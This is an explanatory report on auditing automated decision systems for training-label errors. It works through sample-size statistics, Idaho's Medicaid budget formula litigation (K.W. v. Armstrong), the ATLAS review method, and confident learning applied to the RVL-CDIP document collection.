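Neither paper tests whether the labels were right. Zaccour and colleagues assumed the auditor had the true outcomes. For the parole model, they chose a measure that ignores outcomes, because racial bias has historically affected re-arrests. Goyal and colleagues generated their labels with a known rule, so every label was correct, and they measured the gap from the outputs alone.

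A label question needs a different kind of access, as a comparison of two imaginary agencies shows. At the first agency, 40 of every 100 applicants with the same inputs need home care, and assessors record all 40. At the second, 50 of every 100 need it, but assessors miss one in five of them, so the records again show 40. If everything else is equal, the two agencies have identical training data, and the same training program will produce the same model for both, with the same weights and the same answer to every query. An auditor with unlimited queries, complete white-box access and the training data, but nothing else, could not tell the agencies apart.

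The agencies differ only in the case files behind the labels and in what later happened to the people assessed. An auditor can therefore sample the training records and have someone competent judge each sampled case again from its original file. This requires the records, a way to trace each one to its file, and the instructions the assessors followed. The auditor can instead match recent decisions with an independent outcome, such as emergency hospital admissions among people who were refused care. This requires each person's decision and an identifier for the matching, but no access to the model.

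Comparing decisions with an independent outcome can show that the system is wrong about people, and how often. It does not show that the training data caused the mistakes, because outdated records or a badly written rule could cause the same ones. Re-judging old cases shows that the labels were wrong, but not how many decisions changed as a result. An auditor generally needs both methods to establish that an error was inherited and how large it is.

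More access to the model does not replace access to the training data. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, evaluating the data requires outside-the-box access, which full white-box access does not include. The pymetrics audit had close to white-box access but did not check the labels.

Queries and white-box access can still save work by showing which training records to check first. If the model lowers the score for a particular diagnosis without a medical reason, the auditor can start with the records of people with that diagnosis.

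Casper and colleagues describe ways a vendor could grant this access without losing control of its material. In one, the auditor writes tests using a mock version of the model and data, and the vendor then runs them on the real ones. That suits calculations such as error rates by group. But re-reading case files takes human judgment, so the auditor would probably have to work at the vendor's or deployer's premises. Casper and colleagues cite a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person.

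### How many cases per group

Suppose an auditor has an independent outcome and wants to know whether the system makes more mistakes about one group than another. The true error rates are p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.25. The auditor draws n cases from each group and subtracts one observed rate from the other. The result varies from sample to sample, and its standard error, which measures that variation, is

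√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

At the customary 5 per cent significance level, the auditor reports a gap only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the groups were really equal, chance alone would produce so large a gap in one sample out of 20. The auditor also wants a good chance of detecting a gap that exists, which statisticians call power. For 80 per cent power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, or 2.8 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

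n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 20 and 25 per cent, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 cases in each group.

The size of the gap has the greatest effect on the number of cases needed. For rates of 20 and 30 per cent, the formula gives about 290 cases per group, close to the 295 in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a reference table from a Cambridge research unit. Halving the gap from ten points to five makes the number almost four times as large. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* gives 80 per cent power as the usual target and 90 per cent for studies meant to confirm a finding. At 90 per cent, the 0.84 in the formula becomes 1.28, and the auditor needs about 1,460 cases per group for the five-point gap.

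An audit with too few cases tends to favour the vendor. With 300 cases per group, an auditor would detect a difference between rates of 20 and 25 per cent only about 31 per cent of the time, and a vendor could present the likely result, "no significant difference", as proof of fairness. An auditor should calculate the sample size before seeing any results and, if there are too few cases, report the range of differences consistent with the data.

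The standard error also provides a rough check on the reversals in the parole simulation. The model's published accuracy figures imply that it predicted reoffending for about 70 per cent of people, and 57 per cent of those in the data were Black. With these figures, a true gap of 0.07 should appear reversed in about 1 per cent of samples of 1,000 people and 4 or 5 per cent of samples of 500. Zaccour and colleagues report much higher rates, 10 and 25 per cent, which may be partly because they retrained the model for each split and also resampled the data repeatedly. An auditor examining one fixed model is probably less likely to name the wrong group than their figures suggest, but would still fail to detect the gap about a third of the time with a sample of 1,000.

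The 1,090 cases must be people to whom the error rate applies, which for a false negative rate means people who truly have the outcome. If one benefit recipient in ten has been overpaid, the auditor has to investigate about 10,900 recipients in each group to find 1,090 who were overpaid. Finding out what really happened to each person is usually the largest cost of an audit of labels, while queries to a model may cost almost nothing.

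When one group is small, a larger sample of the other group helps only up to a point. If the auditor has 600 cases from the group with the 25 per cent error rate, detecting the gap with 80 per cent power takes about 27,000 cases from the other group. If the auditor has fewer than about 590 cases from the first group, no number of cases from the other group is enough to reach that power.

A statistical test can miss even extreme treatment of a very small group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how many members of a group a system must refuse before the result is statistically significant. In a group of ten, it must refuse at least eight if it refuses 40 per cent of all applicants, and at least nine if it refuses half. If a group is small enough, even refusing every member is not significant. A system that refuses 80 per cent of all applicants, for example,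 would refuse all 13 members of a group by chance more than 5 per cent of the time. An auditor can still investigate those 13 refusals individually, which is the better method for a group this small.

Published fairness research often relies on small groups too. *Same Model, Different People*, a November 2026 paper, compares true positive rates by race in a dataset of diabetes patients, using 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in another.

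With rates near one half, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 23 percentage points between groups of that size. The true uncertainty is greater because the 74 readmissions come from only 62 people. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) also reports how pass-or-fail verdicts changed when the same models ran under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 verdicts whose margin of error included the pass mark changed, and none of the other 43 did. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the verdicts share records, but the result supports publishing a margin of error beside every verdict.

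Comparing many groups further increases the number of cases an audit needs. An auditor who makes ten independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A common remedy is to test each comparison at the 0.5 per cent level, which raises the number of cases needed per group from 1,090 to about 1,850.

### Matching access to the question

An auditor can use these results to request what a particular question requires. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, also ties the degree of access to the question, and suggests that input and output data may be enough to examine unlawful discrimination. The table gives the least access needed to answer each question, assuming that the material is genuine and the sample is large enough.

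| Audit question | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the system approve one group more often than another? | Counts of decisions by group |
| Do error rates differ between groups, judged by the deployer's own outcome records? | A table of correct and incorrect predictions for each group |
| Did a false entry in one person's file cause the refusal? | That person's inputs, and permission to run the corrected case |
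| Does changing a single input change the decision? | Permission to submit queries |
| Which inputs does the model use, and how heavily does each count? | White-box access, or queries that return exact scores if the formula is simple |
| Does the system predict a stand-in target? | Documentation of what the label records and how the deployer uses the score |
| Were the training labels true? | A sample of training records, the case files behind them and the labelling instructions |
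| Are the system's decisions wrong about people, and for which groups? | Individual decisions matched with an independent outcome |
| Did faulty training labels cause those wrong decisions? | The material for both of the previous two questions, and enough information about the model to rule out other causes |

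## Checking the training records, with Idaho's Medicaid formula as the example

Once an auditor has the training records and the case files behind them, checking the labels takes six steps:

1. Find out who recorded each field and why.
2. Count the records that dropped out at each stage of preparation.
3. Match the remaining records to their source.
4. Compare the people in the data with the people the system serves.
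5. Have two reviewers judge a random sample again without seeing the recorded answers.
6. Report error rates separately for each group.

The lawsuit K.W. v. Armstrong made public much of the evidence needed to apply the first four steps to the formula that set care budgets in Idaho. The published rulings contain no record of an attempt at the last two steps.

The people who sued are adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for care in an institution but live at home or in the community with Medicaid-funded help. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sets a yearly limit on that help for each of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme. In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), Richard Eppink, legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, says people began contacting him because their assistance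 had suddenly dropped by 20 or 30 per cent.

### How the formula set a budget

The US District Court for the District of Idaho described the method in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor from a contractor visited each participant, usually with a guardian or relative present, and ticked boxes on a form of about six pages. The assessor then copied the answers into a spreadsheet that attached a dollar amount to each. For help with using the toilet, for instance, the choices were "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support", and "total support" brought more money than "assistance".

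Every budget started from a fixed amount called the constant. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant for 2011–12 was $24,477. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,191 for her age and added $8,882 for her living situation, which brought the running total to $30,168. It then adjusted the total up or down for other answers to produce the final budget, and K.C. had to choose services that cost no more than that.

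The Department had used statistical software to calculate the dollar amounts from participants' records for 2009 and 2010. Each record joined a person's assessment answers to the claims Medicaid had paid for that person. The court did not say what the formula was fitted to predict, but it was probably the total of those claims or something close to it. If so, the formula used paid claims as a stand-in for need. Someone who needed a night carer but couldn't find one would have had low claims, and the formula would have predicted low costs for people with similar answers.

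### Who recorded each field, and why

The purpose of a data field affects which mistakes people notice in it. Staff keep claims data to pay care providers. A provider who receives too little will complain, so the amounts are likely to be right for services that someone delivered and billed. But late bills can leave a year's total incomplete, and the total doesn't include services a person went without.

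Idaho's assessment answers had other weaknesses. Part of each assessment came from the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised (SIB-R), a booklet of about 20 pages. On 13 of those pages, the assessor rated how well the person could do tasks such as copying a circle or asking for food at the table. Another four pages covered harmful behaviour. The assessor added up each page and copied the totals by hand onto separate worksheets. The court noted that assessors could misjudge a person's abilities or make mistakes when adding and copying, and that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

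An auditor should ask the people who filled in a field what they did when they were unsure, what a blank means, whether anyone gained from a particular answer, and when the form last changed. Sometimes nobody knows. Eppink told Stanley that when he asked officials under oath how the assessment became a dollar figure, each named someone else, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle". If no one can explain a field, the auditor should check a larger sample of it later.

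### Counting the records that dropped out

The Department began with 3,512 records. The table follows them to the finished formula. Figures marked "about" come from subtracting the court's rounded numbers.

| Stage | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Records from 2009 and 2010 | | 3,512 |
| Plainly erroneous | about 1,300 | about 2,212 |
| Medicaid number matched nothing in the Department's systems | 643 | about 1,569 |
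| Incomplete or unbelievable entries | about 571 | 998 loaded into the software |
| Assessment answers missing | 265 | 733 used |

One of the unbelievable entries was a budget of 24 million dollars for a single participant. The court reported that over 18 per cent of the records at that stage were incomplete or unbelievable and that 243 had obviously incomplete totals of paid claims. Even if no record had both faults, together they explain only about 530 of the 571 lost records. An auditor would ask the Department what happened to the other few dozen.

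The last loss is the easiest to overlook because many statistical programs skip any record with a blank input without giving a warning. The Department knew that its software had used only 733 of the 998 records but did not find out why at the time. A later analysis showed that the other 265 lacked crucial assessment answers. Comparing the number of records loaded with the number used takes a minute and should be routine.

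The court wrote that 66 per cent of the original sample went unused, but by its own counts the figure is 79 per cent, because only 733 of the 3,512 records were used. The court probably measured from the 2,212 records left after the first discard, of which 67 per cent went unused. The reasons it gave for the 66 per cent also fit this reading, because they were unmatched numbers, missing assessment answers and missing claims data, with no mention of the plainly erroneous records. Eppink told Stanley that the state threw out two-thirds of its records, which is too low if it refers to all the records the Department started with, since the state discarded nearly four-fifths of those.

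Losing this many records matters most if the people dropped from the data differ from those kept. The auditor can test this with whatever fields remain in the discarded records. For example, if the 265 people without complete assessments had much higher claims than the 733, the formula would have been fitted mostly to people who were cheaper to support.

### Matching records and comparing coverage

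An unmatched number may be a typing error, may have been replaced by the agency, or may belong to someone who was never in the programme. The auditor can look up the people in a few dozen unmatched records by name and date of birth. If most are found, the developer could have recovered the other unmatched records in the same way.

False matches do more harm than failed ones. A record that fails to match drops out of the data, but one with a mistyped number may match a stranger and stay in with the stranger's spending as its label. The auditor should also sample the successful matches and confirm that the name and date of birth agree in both records. It also helps to pick case files from the agency's archive and look for them in the training data, because an auditor who starts from the training data can't find people who are missing from it.

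To compare coverage, the auditor divides each group's share of the training records by its share of the people served. A result well below 1 means the group is underrepresented. In Idaho this comparison showed that Region 3, which includes the city of Caldwell, had far fewer records than its size warranted. Derrick Snow, the Department's principal research analyst, called the difference "substantial" under oath and attributed it to a change in how the region kept its database.

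Whether uneven regional coverage in the records distorted budgets depends on whether support for people with the same answers costs the same everywhere. Suppose a region has 20 per cent of the participants but only 8 per cent of the records, support there costs 3,000 dollars more for a person with the same answers, and nothing in the formula indicates where someone lives. The formula spreads the extra cost over everyone, adding 0.08 × 3,000, or 240 dollars, to each budget. With correct coverage it would add 600. Budgets in the region are therefore 2,760 dollars too low, and would still be 2,400 too low with correct coverage, because the formula doesn't adjust for the region's higher costs. There is some evidence that location mattered in Idaho. According to Eppink, the state's own tests had found disproportionate results for different parts of the state that nobody could explain.

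### Judging a random sample again

None of the checks so far can find a plausible mistake in a record that matches its source. To find one, a competent reviewer has to read the case file and decide the question again from scratch.

The reviewers should not see the recorded label or the system's score, because people who know the earlier answer tend to agree with it. They should also answer the question that the decision depends on, such as whether the person needed daily care, because a reviewer who follows the original instructions exactly will repeat any error in them. Some cases will need an interview or an independent outcome, since the file lacks anything the first assessor didn't write down.

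Two reviewers work separately, and a third settles their disagreements. Suppose they agree on 270 of 300 cases, or 90 per cent. If each of them answers "needed care" in 125 cases, they would agree on 51.4 per cent by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved:

(0.900 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.79

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two careful reviewers score near 0, the question is probably unclear, and the auditor can't say which of the original labels are wrong. Settling disagreements also matters because a reviewer working alone who makes a mistake in 2 per cent of cases would report about six errors in 300 flawless records.

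Even a small random sample with no errors puts a useful limit on the likely error rate. If 1 per cent of the labels in a large file were wrong, the chance that 300 randomly drawn records would all be right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 records can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3/n when a sample of n records contains no errors. A sample of 300 works about as well for a file of a million cases as for one of ten thousand. If 12 of the 300 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7 per cent.

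The limit applies only to the file as a whole. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of the records, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of its members. Even if all 15 records are clean, the auditor can rule out only error rates above 18 per cent for that group. The auditor has to sample such a group separately, and needs another 300 records to establish the same 1 per cent limit for it.

Auditors also need to report the direction of labelling errors. Suppose a group has 1,000 training records, 320 labelled "needed care" and 680 labelled "did not need care". Reviewers recheck 200 records with each label. They confirm all the positive labels but find that 24 of the 200 negatives, or 12 per cent, belong to people who needed care. At that rate, about 82 of the 680 negatives are wrong, so about 402 people in the group needed care and one in five of them was mislabelled. An auditor who reported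 only that 8 per cent of the labels were wrong would hide this one-sided error, which raises the real threshold for care.

### ATLAS: sending reviewers where mistakes matter

Reviewers who sample records at random spend most of their time on ones that are almost certainly right. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (October 2026), Lin, Krever and colleagues proposed ATLAS, a method that uses the results of earlier checks to choose which record to check next. They built it for biodiversity credits, which pay landowners according to the wildlife that sensors record on their land. In their data from Kenya, the submitted species labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, and the expert-corrected labels gave 4.94. Mislabelling a common animal as a rare one inflates such a score, while mixing up two common species barely changes it.

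ATLAS divides the records into small sets that share a label and, where useful, a source such as a camera station. For each set it predicts how often experts will correct the label and in what way. It then favours sets that are large and whose effect on the final figure is still uncertain. If the figure is simply the share of wrong labels, and e is the predicted error rate in a set of M unchecked records, the set's priority is

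M × √( e(1 − e) )

Suppose an agency holds 8,000 records with a predicted error rate of 1 per cent and 2,000 from a careless office with a predicted rate of 20 per cent. Their priorities are about 796 and 800, so each set gets about half the checks, although the careless office supplied only a fifth of the records. ATLAS also reserves some checks for sampling each set in proportion to its size, in case the predictions are wrong.

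Checking suspicious records more often would normally bias the estimate of the overall error rate. If both predictions are correct, the true rate is 4.8 per cent, but dividing the errors found by the records checked would give 10.5 per cent. ATLAS corrects for this by weighting each result by its set's share of the records divided by that set's share of the checks. A result from the large set counts 1.6 times and one from the careless office 0.4 times. With this weighting, poor predictions require more checks but do not bias the estimate.

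Auditors also like to check the results as they come in and stop when the margin of error is small enough. This is a mistake with an ordinary confidence interval, because an auditor who checks often enough will eventually see one that excludes the true value. Lin and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence, a range that stays valid throughout the audit. For each possible value of the final figure, the method places two imaginary bets, one that the truth is higher and one that it is lower. Each stake grows when the results favour its side. If the value is the true one, the bets are fair, and a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The method discards every value for which either stake has reached 40, and the remaining values form a 95 per cent range.

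On the 33,403 Kenyan labels, ATLAS needed a median of 603 expert checks to establish the error rate to within two percentage points at 95.5 per cent confidence. With the same statistics but records drawn at random, it needed 814. Serfling's bound, an older formula that gives a firm guarantee for a sample size fixed in advance, needed 4,154. ATLAS's method of choosing records cut the checks by 26 per cent for the Kenyan labels but by only 4 per cent for a collection of labelled text, and Lin and colleagues expect little gain where errors are spread evenly. The reduction was between 36 and 71 per cent for more complicated figures, such as the diversity score.

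They also tried a version that needs fewer checks but relies on modelling assumptions. It estimated the diversity score after a median of 250 checks, and its range contained the true value at the stopping point in 96 of 100 runs. The range contained the true value throughout the run in only 71, so an auditor who expects the vendor to dispute the result should prefer the guaranteed version.

Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on wildlife, images and text, but not on benefit records. It would suit fields with a few fixed answers, such as Idaho's four levels of help with the toilet. An auditor could weight each mistake by the money attached to it, so that "total support" entered as "independent" counts far more than an error of one level. Idaho's formula was probably trained to predict a dollar amount, which the auditor would first have to sort into bands. The method assumes the expert's answer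 is correct, so the second reviewer is still needed. It measures the mistakes in the records, but to find out how much they changed the formula, the auditor would have to correct them and fit the formula again.

### Idaho's defence of the formula

The Department argued that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound formula and that the lost records were therefore irrelevant. The court replied that even if this was true, so many known errors pointed to substantial unknown ones and to a lack of quality control. It also cited the shortage of records from Region 3 as a reason for doubt.

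The 733 people were the ones whose records happened to be complete, not a random sample. The Department had a point about sampling error, since a random sample of that size may well be enough for a formula of this kind.

The court's inference about unknown errors is reasonable, but it doesn't give an error rate. The discarded records affected the formula only by their absence, so the important number is how many of the 733 kept records were wrong. The rulings do not report that anyone measured this. A budget of 24 million dollars is obviously a mistake, but 42,000 dollars entered as 24,000 looks normal. Checking 300 of the 733 records against their files would have done much to settle the dispute. If all 300 had been right, the Department could have said with 95 per cent confidence that at most five of the 733 were wrong. This limit is tighter than usual because the sample would have covered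 so many of the records.

The Department's other defence was that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The court answered that this could be true while hundreds of people had too little. If nine people each have 5,000 dollars to spare and a tenth person is 20,000 short, the average still shows 2,500 to spare. The spending figures also couldn't show how much anyone needed beyond their budget. Participants had to keep their plans within budget, so a person with far too little money would appear as someone who spent the full amount.

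The court concluded that the formula would give 10 to 15 per cent of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people, an inadequate budget. Both figures were estimates by the Department's own staff, because the Department had never counted how many people received too little. Jean Christensen, a programme manager, had said that about 15 per cent of participants had a budget that "may need to be enhanced", and Snow had estimated up to 10 per cent. The Department also knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. Christensen said the Department had meant to test the formula regularly but stopped on legal advice while the lawsuit was running.

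The decision also reports that 62 per cent of reviewed budgets went up before the Department abolished "reconsideration", in which a staff member reviewed the formula's result. This percentage can't be applied to all budgets, because people with a large shortfall had the most reason to ask for a review. The decision does not give the number of reviews. If 500 of 3,600 participants had asked for one, 310 budgets would have gone up, or about 9 per cent of the total.

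With reconsideration gone, appeals were the main way to correct a budget, and the court found them badly inadequate. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which no regulation defined. People whose requests failed did not learn why, and a hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the amount. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state paid nobody to prepare an appeal for them.

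The court held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. It ordered the Department to produce plans to improve the formula and test it regularly, define "health and safety", find each participant a suitable representative, and let people use the assessment booklet in appeals. It did not decide how to repair the formula, because the two sides' experts disagreed.

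The lawsuit also did not establish how much of the harm came from errors in the training data. The data were poor and many budgets were too low, but no one traced a low budget back to wrong records. Stale data, assessors' mistakes and what Eppink called fundamental statistical flaws in the formula could all have contributed. The plaintiffs' experts cost about $50,000 by Eppink's estimate, and the court awarded $400,234 for the first four years of lawyers' fees.

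### The fight over secrecy

Idaho built the formula itself, yet when Eppink first asked how it produced the cuts, officials said that was a trade secret. The lawsuit began on 18 January 2012, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Eppink recalled that the judge ordered disclosure within a couple of weeks. The court's *Preliminary Injunction* listed the material by date and version, including two versions of the budget calculator dated four days apart in July 2009, so a request for "the formula" might have produced just one of them.

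In June 2016, after the two sides had settled this part of the case, the court turned the order into a lasting public right. Its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) lets anyone inspect and copy Idaho's past, present and future models for setting these budgets, along with the software, data and studies behind them and the instructions for assessors. The state may black out only what would identify a participant or what a lawful privilege protects. The right covers nearly everything the six steps require, apart from the identifiable case files.

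The judgment did not cover the SIB-R booklet, whose copyright belonged to its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt. Participants could look at their completed booklets but could not copy them or use them at a hearing. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn to give the answers that bring the most money. The court had already ruled in its March 2016 decision that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed these concerns, and that a protective order and access to only the scoring pages would address most of those concerns.

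The replacement had the same problem. A settlement that the court approved in January 2017 required Idaho to introduce a new way of setting budgets. The state chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale (SIS-A), owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). Budgets would have come from tables of typical services for each level of need instead of a formula fitted to old records. In 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for participants to have access to the SIS-A manual, which contains the guidance assessors use to score each item. AAIDD refused, and the Department asked the court to keep the manual from participants.

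Magistrate Judge Candy Dale denied the Department's request in August 2023 (*Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2023). Dale reasoned that people could not show that an assessor had scored them wrongly without knowing how the scoring was meant to work. The plaintiffs had not asked for the manual to be published generally, and Dale did not order it. Dale wrote that participants may need all or part of the manual once they receive notice of a cut and are deciding whether to appeal. Alternatively, Dale wrote, the two sides could agree to provide independent assessors who had the manual and could testify for participants. At the time, AAIDD was selling the manual on its public website, and its policy on buyers' qualifications did not explicitly stop anyone from buying it.

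AAIDD would not accept even this limited access. It had let its contract with Idaho's assessment company lapse in June 2023. It could afford to lose Idaho, since 20 other states and the District of Columbia used the assessment, according to Lutz (2023) in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*. The Department then tried to have the question heard again, arguing that Dale had lacked the authority to give a final ruling. Judge Lynn Winmill refused in the court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) because the Department itself had asked Dale for a final ruling. He added that he agreed with all of Dale's analysis.

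By March 2025 Idaho had missed the court's deadline for a new system by almost three years and was still using the old formula. In the *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the Department in contempt and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring, mainly because it had postponed the new system on its own authority while special rules on federal pandemic funding applied. He did not blame the Department for choosing SIS-A. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three assessments, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether participants could see the manual. An agency can ask the vendor this in writing when it is choosing a tool.

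The old formula does less damage than it once did because, while Idaho looks for a replacement, each participant's budget stays at the highest level the person has received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. In November 2024, the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who reports to the judge, to help the two sides agree on a new system. The state then scheduled public sessions for September 2025 on which assessment to use, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

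The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), a paper for a state senate committee, says the state was "back to square one" in January 2026. It attributes this to a court order to find a completely different model. But the 2023 ruling had only refused to keep the manual from participants, and Idaho lost the tool because AAIDD withdrew.

The delay has also affected care providers. In 2022 the legislature raised their pay, partly for services that were to arrive with the new system. In 2026 it cut $21.8 million from their payments for the year starting in July, and some lawmakers argued the money had been meant for a budget tool that never came into use, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026).

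## Finding wrong labels with software, and when that fails

Reviewers could have re-read all 733 records behind Idaho's formula. Other systems learn from hundreds of thousands, so an auditor with time to read a few hundred has to choose which ones. Software can help by listing the labels most likely to be wrong. It finds scattered mistakes well but often misses mistakes that record-keepers made consistently, which are the ones a model learns best.

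### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the procedure and supply free software for it, called cleanlab. A class is one of the possible labels, such as "defaulted" or "repaid". The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the records into four parts, train a model on three of them and predict the labels in the fourth. Repeat this until every record has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
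2. For each class, take the records that carry its label and average the probability the model gave to that class. The average is the threshold for the class.
3. Assign a record to a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability.
4. Flag every record whose assigned class differs from its label.

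These ten loans show how it works:

| Loan | Recorded label | Predicted chance of default | Predicted chance of repayment | Assigned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defaulted | 0.90 | 0.10 | Defaulted |
| B | Defaulted | 0.80 | 0.20 | Defaulted |
| C | Defaulted | 0.70 | 0.30 | Defaulted |
| D | Defaulted | 0.10 | 0.90 | Repaid (flag) |
| E | Repaid | 0.05 | 0.95 | Repaid |
| F | Repaid | 0.10 | 0.90 | Repaid |
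| G | Repaid | 0.15 | 0.85 | Repaid |
| H | Repaid | 0.20 | 0.80 | Repaid |
| I | Repaid | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| J | Repaid | 0.75 | 0.25 | Defaulted (flag) |

The threshold for "defaulted" is the average of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, which is 0.625. The threshold for "repaid" is the average repayment chance of loans E to J, which is 0.70. The method flags loan D because its repayment chance of 0.90 is above the "repaid" threshold, and loan J because its default chance of 0.75 is above the "defaulted" threshold. It doesn't flag loan I, which reaches neither threshold. A simpler rule that flags every label the model disagrees with would also have flagged loan I.

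The method also estimates the total number of wrong labels. It assigned all four "defaulted" loans to a class and flagged one, for an estimate of one wrong label. It assigned only five of the six "repaid" loans to a class and flagged one, so it scales the estimate for that group up to 6 × 1/5, or 1.2. The total estimate is 2.2 wrong labels in ten.

Separate thresholds matter when one outcome is rare. If few loans default, a model may predict an average default probability of only 0.3 even for real defaulters. The default threshold is then 0.3, and the method can flag a false "repaid" label that a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss.

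Northcutt and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. The main conditions are that errors in the predictions never push a probability across its threshold, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The label-error formula also assumes the second condition, which doesn't hold when wrong labels fall mostly on one group.

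Flags are also harder to interpret for loans than for photographs, because a photograph usually shows whether "cat" is the right label, while a borrower's details don't determine whether the loan will be repaid. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, about 100 will default, and with the thresholds above the method would flag all of them even if every label is true. Loan D may be one of these correctly labelled defaults. The auditor therefore can't count a flagged loan as an error without checking its file.

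The method became well known for exposing mistakes in the data that researchers use to compare AI models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They showed flagged items to five paid online workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three accepted it. On average, the workers confirmed 51 per cent of the flags. The average error rate was at least 3.3 per cent, and could be higher because nobody checked the items the method had not flagged. On the mislabelled items, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often.

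### The RVL-CDIP audit

To find out how many errors the method misses, someone has to check every label by hand. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports such a check. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against US tobacco companies, used by researchers to test software that sorts documents. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo or invoice. The original release did not define these categories, and there is no record of who assigned the labels.

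Larson and Leach wrote definitions of the categories after looking at 1,000 pages from each. Seven volunteer undergraduates then checked all 400,000 labels over about two years, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers. On 1,500 pages used to test consistency, agreement between the reviewers was 0.74, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people.

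About 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong. Roughly half of the mislabelled pages fitted no category, and most of the others belonged in a different one. The error rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31.3 per cent for letters. The errors also followed a pattern, as 84 per cent of the "letters" that reviewers moved to another category were memos.

The true rate may be higher still, because the reviewers worked in batches of 1,000 pages with the same recorded label and so were not blind to it. An earlier sample of 16,000 training pages had suggested a rate of 9.8 per cent, and the full review found 10.45 per cent in the same part of the collection. Sampling error alone does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that some mistakes only become visible across many pages, such as press releases filed under both "news article" and "presentation".

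Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven models trained on the original labels. The reviewers had found a wrong or unsure label on 11.8 per cent of these pages. Depending on the model, confident learning estimated that 2.0 to 6.0 per cent of the labels were wrong. It caught 10.5 to 22.8 per cent of the wrong labels, and 40 to 57 per cent of its flags were right. It caught the fewest with the most accurate model. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label worked better, catching 23.5 to 38.4 per cent of the wrong labels, and a similar share of the flags were right.

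The flags also gave a misleading picture of where the errors were:

| Recorded category | Labels wrong or unsure, by review | Pages flagged | Wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 12.3% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 40.2% |
| Résumé | 1.5% | 1.6% | 32.0% |

An auditor who ranked the categories by number of flags would have put presentations ahead of letters, although letters had almost five times the error rate.

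The method still saved work. Larson and Leach found that 34.5 to 40 per cent of the 4,719 pages with the most suspicious labels had a wrong or uncertain label, about three times the share in a random selection. An auditor can use the method to collect examples of mistakes quickly, but not to count them.

### Why consistent errors escape

Confident learning checks each label against the predictions of a model trained on the other labels, so its success depends on how many of those labels are right. Suppose 1,000 people with the same recognisable profile all needed daily care. If assessors wrongly recorded "no need" for 200 of them, the model estimates each person's chance of needing care at 0.8, and the 200 false labels stand out. If assessors made that error for 800 of them, the estimate falls to 0.2, and the method will probably flag the 200 correct labels instead.

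The tobacco pages contain a clear case of this. Some are only placeholders stating that the image is not available online, and most of these are labeled "advertisement". The test set has 54 placeholders, 43 of them with that label. All 45 models that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54, although none is an advertisement. Confident learning therefore has no basis for flagging the 43 wrong labels that match the predictions.

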